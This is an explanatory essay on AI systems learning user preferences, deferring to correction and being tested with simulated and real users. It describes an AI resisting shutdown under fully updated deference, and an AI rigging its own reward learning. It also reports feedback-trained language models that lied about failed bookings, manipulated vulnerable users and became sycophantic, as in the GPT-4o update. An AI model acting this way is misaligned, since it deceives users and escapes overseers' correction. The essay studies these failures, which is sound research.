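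The user's mistakes weaken the argument for waiting. If she decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth 3.3 points, still well above the 1 point for ordering at once. But if the program is 99% sure that the tank is right, ordering at once is worth 4.80 points and waiting 4.44, so it should bypass her. At 80% confidence, it should defer to anyone who errs less than 43% of the time. At 99%, it should defer only if she errs less than 3% of the time, and at 100% only if she never errs.

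Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for this balance when the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

gain from waiting = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(override).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and *π*′ is its slope, which measures how much more readily she approves better actions. The second term is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

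A designer could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. In the simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The game also includes no penalty for taking up the human's time. If the shopping program is 99% confident and its user never errs, waiting gains it only 0.15 points, so a penalty of that size for interrupting the user would cancel the benefit.

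### When there is nothing left to learn

The off-switch paper acknowledges at the end that in its model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Suppose the shopping program could also find out whether the tank is right by searching the user's files, with half a point deducted for the search. Searching would be worth 3.5 points, compared with 3.3 for waiting on a user who errs one time in ten, so the program would do better by disabling the switch and searching the files.

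The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls the general objection fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people want one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, someone lunges for the off switch. This is evidence against blue paperclips, but the AI still can't tell which of the other two people want. According to the assistance game argument, it should let people switch it off, since they will go on to pursue what they really value. MIRI points out that the AI can instead resist, learn everything it can about people's preferences, and then act on its conclusion. By the AI's own estimate, this is better than being switched off. If its way of interpreting people is flawed, its conclusion will be wrong, and by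 then no correction will change it.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both game papers, replied that a well-designed AI would start by giving some probability to every goal people might have, and would act cautiously and ask permission while it was uncertain. MIRI's AI goes wrong, he argued, because its designers gave the true goal a probability of zero. Even if the AI settled on a goal 0.1% away from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

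Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop deferring once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can see that moment coming and protect itself in advance. He expects any rule people now know how to write for learning their values to end up far from what they really value. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky's argument works if the AI can end up with a wrong model that no evidence will correct, and that Russell's works otherwise.

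### Both sides in the calculator

Overruling the user's yes looks better from Russell's side of the argument. After the yes, the calculator's expected loss is 2.86 points if it runs for 24 seconds and 3.98 points if it stops at 6.25 seconds, when the 4% answer appears. If the user is one of the few with *k* = 8 who pressed yes by accident, continuing reduces her loss by about 15 points, and she would probably be glad of it.

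But the most likely user, with a probability of 69%, has a *k* of 1/8 and meant what she said. She loses nearly half a point by waiting another 18 seconds for precision she has just declined. If she says yes again and the calculator treats that answer as independent of the first, the planned wait only falls to 11 seconds. Even if the model of her preferences is well calibrated, she may reasonably feel that the button doesn't work.

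A user whose true *k* is 64 has the opposite problem. Her best stopping time is 400 seconds, when the error is 0.5% and her loss is 48 points. But the calculator considers only 1/8, 1 and 8 as values of *k*. After she rejects 20 answers with a 4% error, it gives *k* = 8 a probability of 99%. It then runs for about 100 seconds and stops at an error of about 1%. Its expected loss is about 12 points, but her actual loss is 68. Once it has settled on *k* = 8, it assigns no value to asking her anything, and if she rejects the 1% answer too, it can treat the rejection only as a slip.

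This is fully updated deference on a small scale, with a mild result. Because the loss curve is so flat near its lowest point, her loss is only 42% higher than it had to be, and a *k* 10% too low would have added only about 0.1%. That fits Russell's reply, but it depends on the calculator's loss formula and covers only mistakes about *k*, so it wouldn't help a user whose calculator had used the wrong month.

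### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to make "stop" binding. The designer separates "this will do", which the calculator treats as evidence, from "stop", which it must follow whatever its preference model predicts. The calculator estimates that stopping after the yes adds 1.12 points to the expected loss, though computing in the background would recover some of that. This doesn't help the user with *k* = 64, who needs the calculator to continue, so "keep going" should be binding as well.

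Another remedy is to consider more values of *k*. Suppose the designer gives *k* = 64 a starting probability of 1% and the other three values 33% each. Before any reply, the calculator then plans to run for only 7 seconds longer, 59 instead of 52. Suppose also that users with *k* = 8 accept a 1% error nine times in ten and users with *k* = 64 accept it one time in ten. Even after 20 rejections of a 4% error, the probability of *k* = 64 is only about 3%, because both kinds of user reject that error equally often. One rejection of a 1% error then raises the probability to 21%, and a second, on another sum, raises it to 71%. The calculator then plans to run for 329 seconds.

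The designer can also reserve some probability for the chance that none of the values is right. If this "something else" starts at 2%, with yes and no equally likely under it, and *k* = 8 has the other 98%, three rejections of a 1% error raise it to 9%, then 34%, then 72%. The calculator has no loss formula for "something else", so it can't work out a stopping time. It can instead stop relying on its model, show the user its assumptions and let her decide.

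| Remedy | After the yes to 4% | For the user with *k* = 64 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding "stop" and "keep going" | She gets her answer at once | She can run it for 400 seconds | It obeys accidental presses too |
| More values of *k* | It still overrules her | It learns her *k* in a few replies | The designer has to think of the value |
| A reserved chance of being wrong | It still overrules her | It notices that its model doesn't fit | It doesn't learn what would fit |

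The binding buttons are the only remedy that works in both cases, and they don't depend on the preference model being right. A calculator should have them. The other two remedies remain useful because she won't want to guide the system through every calculation.

Doing the same for a powerful AI is harder. The calculator's designer can write a line of code that makes it obey the button, but a system that learns its behavior in training might treat the button as an obstacle to whatever goal it has learned. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an earlier attempt to add obedience to a given utility function made the robot, at best, indifferent to its off switch.

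### When learning rewards influencing the reply

So far the calculator has misread its user's replies, but a badly chosen score can also reward it for changing them. Suppose the designer scores the calculator by its own estimate of the user's loss, and it treats every yes as proof that *k* is 1/8, the value with the lowest losses. It scores better if it words the question so that everyone presses yes. Each user with *k* = 8 then gets a 4% error and loses 32 points, while the calculator records a loss of less than one point.

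*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that prevent, to different degrees, a system from influencing which goal it learns. In an uninfluenceable learning process, facts about the world determine the right goal, and the system's actions only help it find out what that goal is. In an unriggable process, no course of action changes, on average, which goal the system will learn.

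One example is a child who chooses a career by asking a parent. The child adopts whatever goal the parent names. A banker's goal earns 10 points, and a doctor's earns 1.

- Both parents agree, and the child doesn't know on what. Asking either one reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the goal, so the child can influence it.
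- The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this. The process is riggable, because the child picks a career by picking a parent.

A riggable process can lead to choices that are bad for every possible goal. For example, if asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career the child ends up in, the child still asks her, because doing so earns 9 points instead of 1.

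Armstrong and colleagues trained a simple program on a version of this in a small grid, where each move subtracts 0.1 points. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor", but the program's goal stayed an equal mixture of the two careers as long as it asked nobody. Because it could predict their answer, it learned to avoid asking and went straight for the banker's money. This gave it an apparent score of 4.9, whereas asking the father first would have earned it 0.7. Its real score, by the goal the parents would have named, was −0.1.

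They remedy this by defining the goal as what a parent would have said if the program had followed some fixed plan, such as going straight to the mother. The program can still influence what she actually says, but this no longer changes its goal. With this definition it went for the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

The remedy requires designers to settle in advance what counts as asking and whose answer counts, which is a significant drawback here. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A user who wants to change her calculator's assumptions halfway through is asking for the kind of access that makes rigging possible.

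A correct response model removes the calculator's incentive to ask leading questions. The model accounts for the effect of each wording, so the calculator's probabilities after the reply equal, on average, its probabilities before it. A leading question then gives the calculator no information and no advantage. But the designer has to know how each wording affects people, which is hard to measure.

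### Language models trained on users' feedback

Training that reinforces whatever gets good ratings can lead a language model to influence its users, even without an explicit plan to do so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model produced the users' ratings, and training made the best-rated responses more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

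In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described temptations such as drugs or theft and gave good ratings to encouragement. The model had almost always behaved properly before, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage these users.

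Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward harmful encouragement. Their background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize them and encourage them, while it gave the other 98% sound advice. A system that can adapt its answers to each user can therefore also find the users it can exploit. Even a group this small can affect training. Suppose encouragement raises the average rating among that 2% from 0.3 to 0.9, and the model treats everyone else as before. The overall average then rises by 0.012, and training favors this small gain because no loss offsets it.

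Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

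Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the scores were the same as before training. The safety examples improved the scores without making the model much safer.

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems. They describe one setting, in which users enjoy the harmful actions the model recommends, as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it would happen in a real product. The same pattern did appear in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them.

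### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with a model used by millions of people. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

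Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily.
- **A trial with a small number of users** compared ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.
- **Expert testers** tried it by hand. Some felt that its behavior was slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy.

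OpenAI followed the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision. The trial couldn't have settled the matter because it measured much the same thing the new signal had trained the model to produce. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can rate an answer highly today and regret following it next month, but training uses only the rating. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow concerns about a model's behavior to block a release even when trial results look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

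The account gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how much each change contributed. It is good evidence that favorable ratings can accompany worse behavior, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the main cause. People outside the training loop corrected the model by judging its behavior and restoring an older version. A thumbs-down from one user would have gone into the same average that caused the problem.

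### How good the model of the user has to be

Researchers disagree about whether a system with a flawed preference model will keep asking its user what to do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is fairly optimistic about systems that do what the user would approve of at each step. He argues that such a system needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed or manipulated. If its understanding is even roughly right, it will ask its users what to do and let them decide, and their answers will gradually improve it. He accepts the drawback that the system has only as much foresight as its users.

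Wei Dai doubts that this is enough. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he argues that being helpful while keeping someone in control draws on knowledge people can't put into words, such as how to notice that a request is ambiguous. Christiano hopes to build a safe system by breaking tasks into small pieces that a person can check. Dai expects this process to lose much of that knowledge, leaving a system that takes requests too literally. If asked to make some money, it might hack into the user's bank without realising that she would object.

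Christiano replies that this would be a failure of competence. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew she would otherwise correct it. He thinks designers can avoid incorrigibility more reliably than incompetence, and that a system which keeps accepting correction can recover from many failures of competence. He agrees with Dai that a simple starting system couldn't reliably detect its own ambiguities and errors. Dai acknowledges that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility.

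One of Christiano's distinctions in that exchange applies to the calculator. The question "What is the best stopping time if *k* is 8?" has the answer 100 seconds, with no reason to check with the user. The question "My best guess is that *k* is 8, so what should I do?" allows for the guess being wrong, so the answer might be to check with the user. The second question helps only if the calculator gives some probability to being wrong. The calculator that has settled on *k* = 8 would answer 100 seconds to both.

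Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues that people must be able to correct every part of the system through feedback. If they can only give rewards, they can never rule out the hypothesis that the goal is to obtain rewards by any means, because it predicts every reward as well as the intended goal does. The calculator's yes and no buttons likewise only let the user give feedback about *k*. She can't tell the calculator that *k* might be 64, or that she doesn't press yes by accident, though it overruled her because it assumed she might. A settings page where she could change both assumptions would fix both failures.

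Demski considers this kind of access necessary but not sufficient. The system should also discount feedback it got by manipulating people. But a system that decides which feedback is legitimate may throw out a correction it needed.

Max Harms imagines an agent called Cora whose aim is to keep her principal, Prince, able to find and fix her flaws. In one of his stories, Cora notices that she is using more resources than she needs. She believes she could cut her consumption to 80% with no significant loss, or to 45% if she accepted being slow and stupid. She cuts it to 80%, then asks Prince whether that is the right trade-off and whether she is right that it does no harm.

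The calculator faces much the same trade-off between effort and quality, but it would ask only if the reply might reduce the expected loss. Cora asks because her estimate might be flawed in a way she can't detect, so she still has a reason to check as she becomes more confident. When Prince tells her to shut down, she does so without recalculating whether it is a good idea. Fully updated deference is a weaker objection to an agent like this, if anyone can build one. Harms presents the stories as an illustration of the behavior he wants and doesn't claim that training on them would produce it.

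Checking this often also takes up Prince's time. In a later story, he complains that Cora keeps bothering him with trivial things. She waits until he is free, asks what is worth interrupting him for and what she can leave in her journal, and arranges to revisit the question later in case she has become too quiet.

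## Testing a loop before relying on it

Most of the calculator's figures so far depend on its assumptions. For example, asking "Would 2% do?" lowers the average loss to 5.83 points only if users reply as the response model predicts. Before relying on the loop, a designer needs to know how far real users depart from that model, and whether the loop still helps them when they do. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, since they may rule out a bad design before it takes up people's time.

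| Step | What the designer does | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome | Chooses a measure of how well things turn out for the user | The only measure available is the loop's own estimate, or her acceptance |
| 2. Baselines | Compares the loop with simpler versions | A simpler version does as well |
| 3. Simulation | Runs the loop on users who behave as it assumes | The loss differs from the predicted one |
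| 4. Broken assumptions | Makes the simulated users behave differently | A plausible mistake removes the benefit or badly harms some users |
| 5. Study with people | Assigns versions at random | The benefit is unclear, disappears later or leaves one group worse off |
| 6. Monitoring | Keeps checking after a limited release | Replies or outcomes leave the expected range |

### What to measure

Average regret is the most direct measure, but computing it requires knowing what each user wants. In a simulation, the designer chooses each user's *k*, the loss per percentage point of error, so regret is easy to compute. In a study, the designer can set *k* by deducting a fixed sum of money for each second of waiting and another for each percentage point of error. This tests whether the loop can find a *k* that the designer has chosen, but not whether people have a stable *k* in their own affairs.

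Measures of user effort should include both the number of questions and the time they take. The trained assistant that M R and colleagues tested asked fewer but longer questions, so counting questions alone would have exaggerated how much effort it saved people.

Calibration measures how closely the response model's predicted probabilities match how often users give those replies. The designer groups the predictions by their stated probability, compares each group with what users did, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the calculator predicts a 90% chance of a yes 300 times and a 30% chance 100 times, and users say yes 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, which average to 12.5 points. Comparing only the overall rates, 75% predicted and 72.5% observed, would miss most of this error.

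Another measure is how accurately the system predicts held-out choices, meaning choices it didn't learn from. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic because people are inconsistent. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four language models, rated each conversation and ranked the models. The model they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. A preference model that predicted 65% of first choices among the four models would therefore be close to the practical limit, while 65% might be poor for a choice between two options.

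### Acceptance and later judgement

More users would press yes if the calculator ran for 100 seconds every time, since more of them would accept a 1% error. But the acceptance rate doesn't count the time they spend waiting, and their average loss would be 7.04 points, compared with 6.30 for the best single running time.

Users also accept an answer before they know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a shopping chatbot on 200 people. One version had learned from ratings that a language model gave straight after a conversation, and the other from ratings it gave after a simulated outcome. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. All participants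 rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The last row uses a scale on which the wrong product scores −1, buying nothing scores 0 and the cheapest suitable product scores 1. A designer who relied only on immediate ratings would have judged the chatbots equal. For the first chatbot, those ratings had no significant correlation with the value of people's decisions. Liang and colleagues explain that someone who hasn't seen the outcome can only rate what she expects, which the chatbot's claims influence.

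Participants weren't spending their own money, and they learned the outcome in the same session, so the study didn't measure how people feel after weeks with a bad purchase. But it shows that immediate ratings can miss a large difference between two systems. It's better to ask the calculator's users for a rating after the tank has arrived.

### The baselines

The table uses the slow calculator's invented numbers, with three equally common values of *k*.

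| Version | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Never ask, and run for 52 seconds | 6.30 |
| Ask "Would 2% do?" | 5.83, plus the interruption |
| Let the user set the precision | 5.25, plus the time to set it, if she chooses correctly |
| Know *k* from the start | 5.25 |

If answering takes no effort, one question closes about 45% of the gap between never asking and perfect knowledge. The benefit vanishes if the interruption is as bad for the user as waiting about 12 seconds, a loss of 0.47 points. If it is only as bad as a 3-second wait, the question still saves 0.35 points and closes a third of the gap.

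The manual setting beats the 3-second question if the user can find the right setting in less than about 17 seconds, and she may only have to do so once for many sums. A designer who leaves the manual setting out of the test could spend months building a loop that performs worse than a slider.

The never-ask version also has to be good. Asking the question appears to save 1.21 points compared with a calculator that always runs for 100 seconds, but even perfect knowledge would save less than that compared with the best fixed time. Li and colleagues needed a never-ask version to find that asking sometimes made models' answers suit their users less well.

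### Simulations that share the system's assumptions

For the first simulation, the designer draws each user's reply from the calculator's own response model. Over enough users, the average loss should be 5.83 points, and any other figure means there is a bug. But the average will be 5.83 even if the response model is wrong, because the same table generates and interprets the replies.

Simulated users can share a system's assumptions in less obvious ways. Montazeralghaem and colleagues tested questions about films on simulated users that answered from a stored profile and said "I don't know" if it didn't contain the answer. The simulation therefore left out any preference that a real person might have but the profile didn't include.

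The designer should therefore change the simulated users while leaving the calculator as it is:

| Change | Never ask | Ask about 2% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 5.83 | 0.47 |
| Only 10% of users have *k* = 8, and the rest divide equally | 3.90 | 3.44 | 0.46 |
| 80% have *k* = 1, and 10% have each of the other values | 4.33 | 4.13 | 0.20 |
| Users with *k* = 8 press yes 40% of the time instead of 10% | 6.30 | 6.34 | −0.04 |

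The saving remains even if the designer badly misjudges how common the most demanding users are. It is much more sensitive to how often those users press yes by accident. If they do so more than about 38% of the time, the question does harm even if it takes no time to answer. The designer should therefore measure this rate before release, and delay the release if the rate could plausibly exceed that threshold. The tests should also include users who agree to everything and users whose *k* isn't on the calculator's list, since both cause problems.

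Some faults affect every version equally, so comparing versions does not reveal them. If the true errors are twice as large as displayed, the losses rise to 10.50 points without the question and 9.71 with it. Asking still looks worthwhile, even though the error bound is wrong. Finishing a sample of calculations in the background, as suggested earlier, would reveal the problem.

### Language models as simulated users

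A language model can play the user as a seemingly independent check, since it doesn't rely on the calculator's response model, but recent comparisons with people show that it introduces its own errors.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, all using the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more patient and gave more information at the start. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. Simulated users also rated the agent more favorably. More capable models didn't reliably simulate users more realistically, and a prompt based on the study's findings made one simulator less realistic overall.

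The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference large enough to hide a real improvement in the agent or create the appearance of one. The success rate varied least between runs when GPT-4o played both parts. This could mean that two copies of a model interpret each other's messages unusually well, though there were only three runs of each pairing.

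Tests with simulated users don't always overstate how well an agent does with real people. Seshadri and colleagues compared the two on 18 of the retail tasks. On tasks the agent had failed every time with a simulated user, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39% of the time with those people. Part of the first gap is probably chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes.

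The most relevant test for a preference elicitation loop is whether a simulated user can stand in for a particular person. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o played each participant, using the person's background, values and stated wishes for AI. The simulated users reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost exactly. But they picked a participant's favourite model only 40% of the time when shown that person's actual conversations, and 32% when they held their own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. They also strongly favoured whichever model came first. Simulated users who held their own conversations chose the first model listed 45% of the time and the last 7%, while people only slightly favoured the last.

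This kind of simulation may be good enough to predict which of two loops most people will like, but not to show that a loop has learned what one person wants. Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt with GPT-4o, which is an old model, so better simulators may narrow the gap.

Simulations also model stopping poorly. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) describes simulated shoppers and viewers whose assigned activity level distorts their apparent tastes. Highly active ones keep choosing items that don't suit them, and less active ones leave too early. The impatient users in M R and colleagues' simulations stopped after a random number of questions. Real participants answered fewer questions when the questions were better, perhaps because they stopped once they had said enough.

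Designers can check a simulator in several ways before trusting it. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) describes testing whether it reproduces the known relative performance of a set of systems. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) had nine people read simulated conversations and judge, among other things, whether a real user would have ended them at the same point. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulated users and having people do a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the simulated and human results differ on which version is better, the designer should go by the human results.

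### A study with people

The main study should randomly assign people to a calculator that asks, one that never asks or one with a manual setting. If users could choose, the patient ones might pick the version that asks, and their patience would make it look better than it is.

With a 3-second interruption, the expected benefit of asking is only 0.35 points, while losses without the question range from about 2 to 13 points depending on the user. If each person used only one version, the study would need about 3,100 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If everyone used both versions on similar sums, in random order, the differences between people would largely cancel out, and about 75 people would be enough. This assumes that each person's *k* is the same for every sum, so a real study would need more people. A question about precision could also change how someone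 judges the next sum. Comparing only each person's first sum would reveal this, although with less data.

Before the study starts, the researchers should publish the main outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding anyone and the groups they will compare. This is called preregistration, and it stops them from trying ten outcomes and reporting the one that worked. M R and colleagues preregistered their study of the image assistant. They later relaxed a time limit, which affected three participants, and readers could see the change. They also compared each final picture with one made from the participant's first request. But they had no group who spent the same time improving their requests without the assistant, so the study doesn't show whether answering the assistant's questions was a better use of that time.

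Researchers should compare everyone they assigned to each version of the loop, including people who gave up. The version affects how many questions users answer, so if researchers compare only users who answered the same number, the groups may differ in other ways.

A week or a month later, the researchers should ask participants whether the result was accurate enough for what they did with it, and whether they would rather have had it sooner. Where possible, they should also check what happened, such as whether the tank overflowed. They can't assume that people who don't reply were satisfied.

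Results for each type of user can differ greatly from the average. In the calculator's model, the question saves 0.84 points for users with *k* = 1/8 and 0.49 for those with *k* = 8, but only 0.08 for those with *k* = 1. A 3-second interruption takes away 0.12 points, so asking leaves users with *k* = 1 slightly worse off. That loss is too small to matter, but a large loss for any group should stop the release even if the average improves.

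Seshadri and colleagues found a more serious difference. Their agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated users also predicted results less accurately for AAVE speakers, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A test that relied on simulated users would have missed much of the problem. Measuring such differences requires enough people in each group. The researchers could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over, so the low success rate in that group (33.4%) is uncertain.

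### Watching for drift

After release, the calculator will mostly ask when its confidence is low, so it will collect few replies from users whose preferences it predicts with high confidence. The designer can fix this by having it ask about a small random share of sums, say 2%, regardless of confidence. It can ask nothing on another 2%, which keeps the never-ask baseline up to date.

Suppose 200 randomly chosen users a week see "Would 2% do?" The response model predicts that 57% will say yes, or about 113. If the model is right, the number would fall between about 100 and 127 in 95% of weeks. An alarm with those limits would still go off by chance two or three times a year, the same problem as checking a confidence interval repeatedly. With limits of 90 and 136, there would be a false alarm about once in 20 years, and a week with 140 yeses would still set off the alarm. After an alarm, the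 calculator should go back to its fixed running time until someone finds the cause.

The cause may be a change in what people are doing rather than in what they want. Suppose a user makes rough estimates and also orders parts:

| | Share of rough estimates | Accepts 2% for estimates | Accepts 2% for orders | Accepts 2% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 75% | 80% | 20% | 65% |
| July, if her tasks changed | 25% | 80% | 20% | 35% |
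| July, if her preferences changed | 75% | 45% | 5% | 35% |

The overall rate falls by the same amount in both versions of July. If her tasks changed, the calculator should keep what it has learned and find out what each sum is for. If her preferences changed, it should give less weight to her old replies. To tell the two cases apart, it has to record the purpose of each sum along with her reply.

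Even within one kind of task, a user's replies may change because of a new display or a faulty error bound rather than a change in her preferences. If many users' replies change on the day of a software update, the update is the likely cause. The designer can also repeat an old question, this time saying what the answer is for ("For a rough estimate of paint, would 2% do?"), and compare the replies.

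The little evidence available suggests that people's broad preferences change slowly. In 2023, participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. They were looking at their own words when they answered, which may have encouraged them to agree. A general wish for honest or concise answers is also likely to last longer than a tolerance for error in one calculation.

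Statistics are slow to detect a change in a single user's responses. If her acceptance rate for estimates falls from 80% to 50%, the calculator needs about 16 replies on estimates to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Letting her see and correct the learned default would be quicker.
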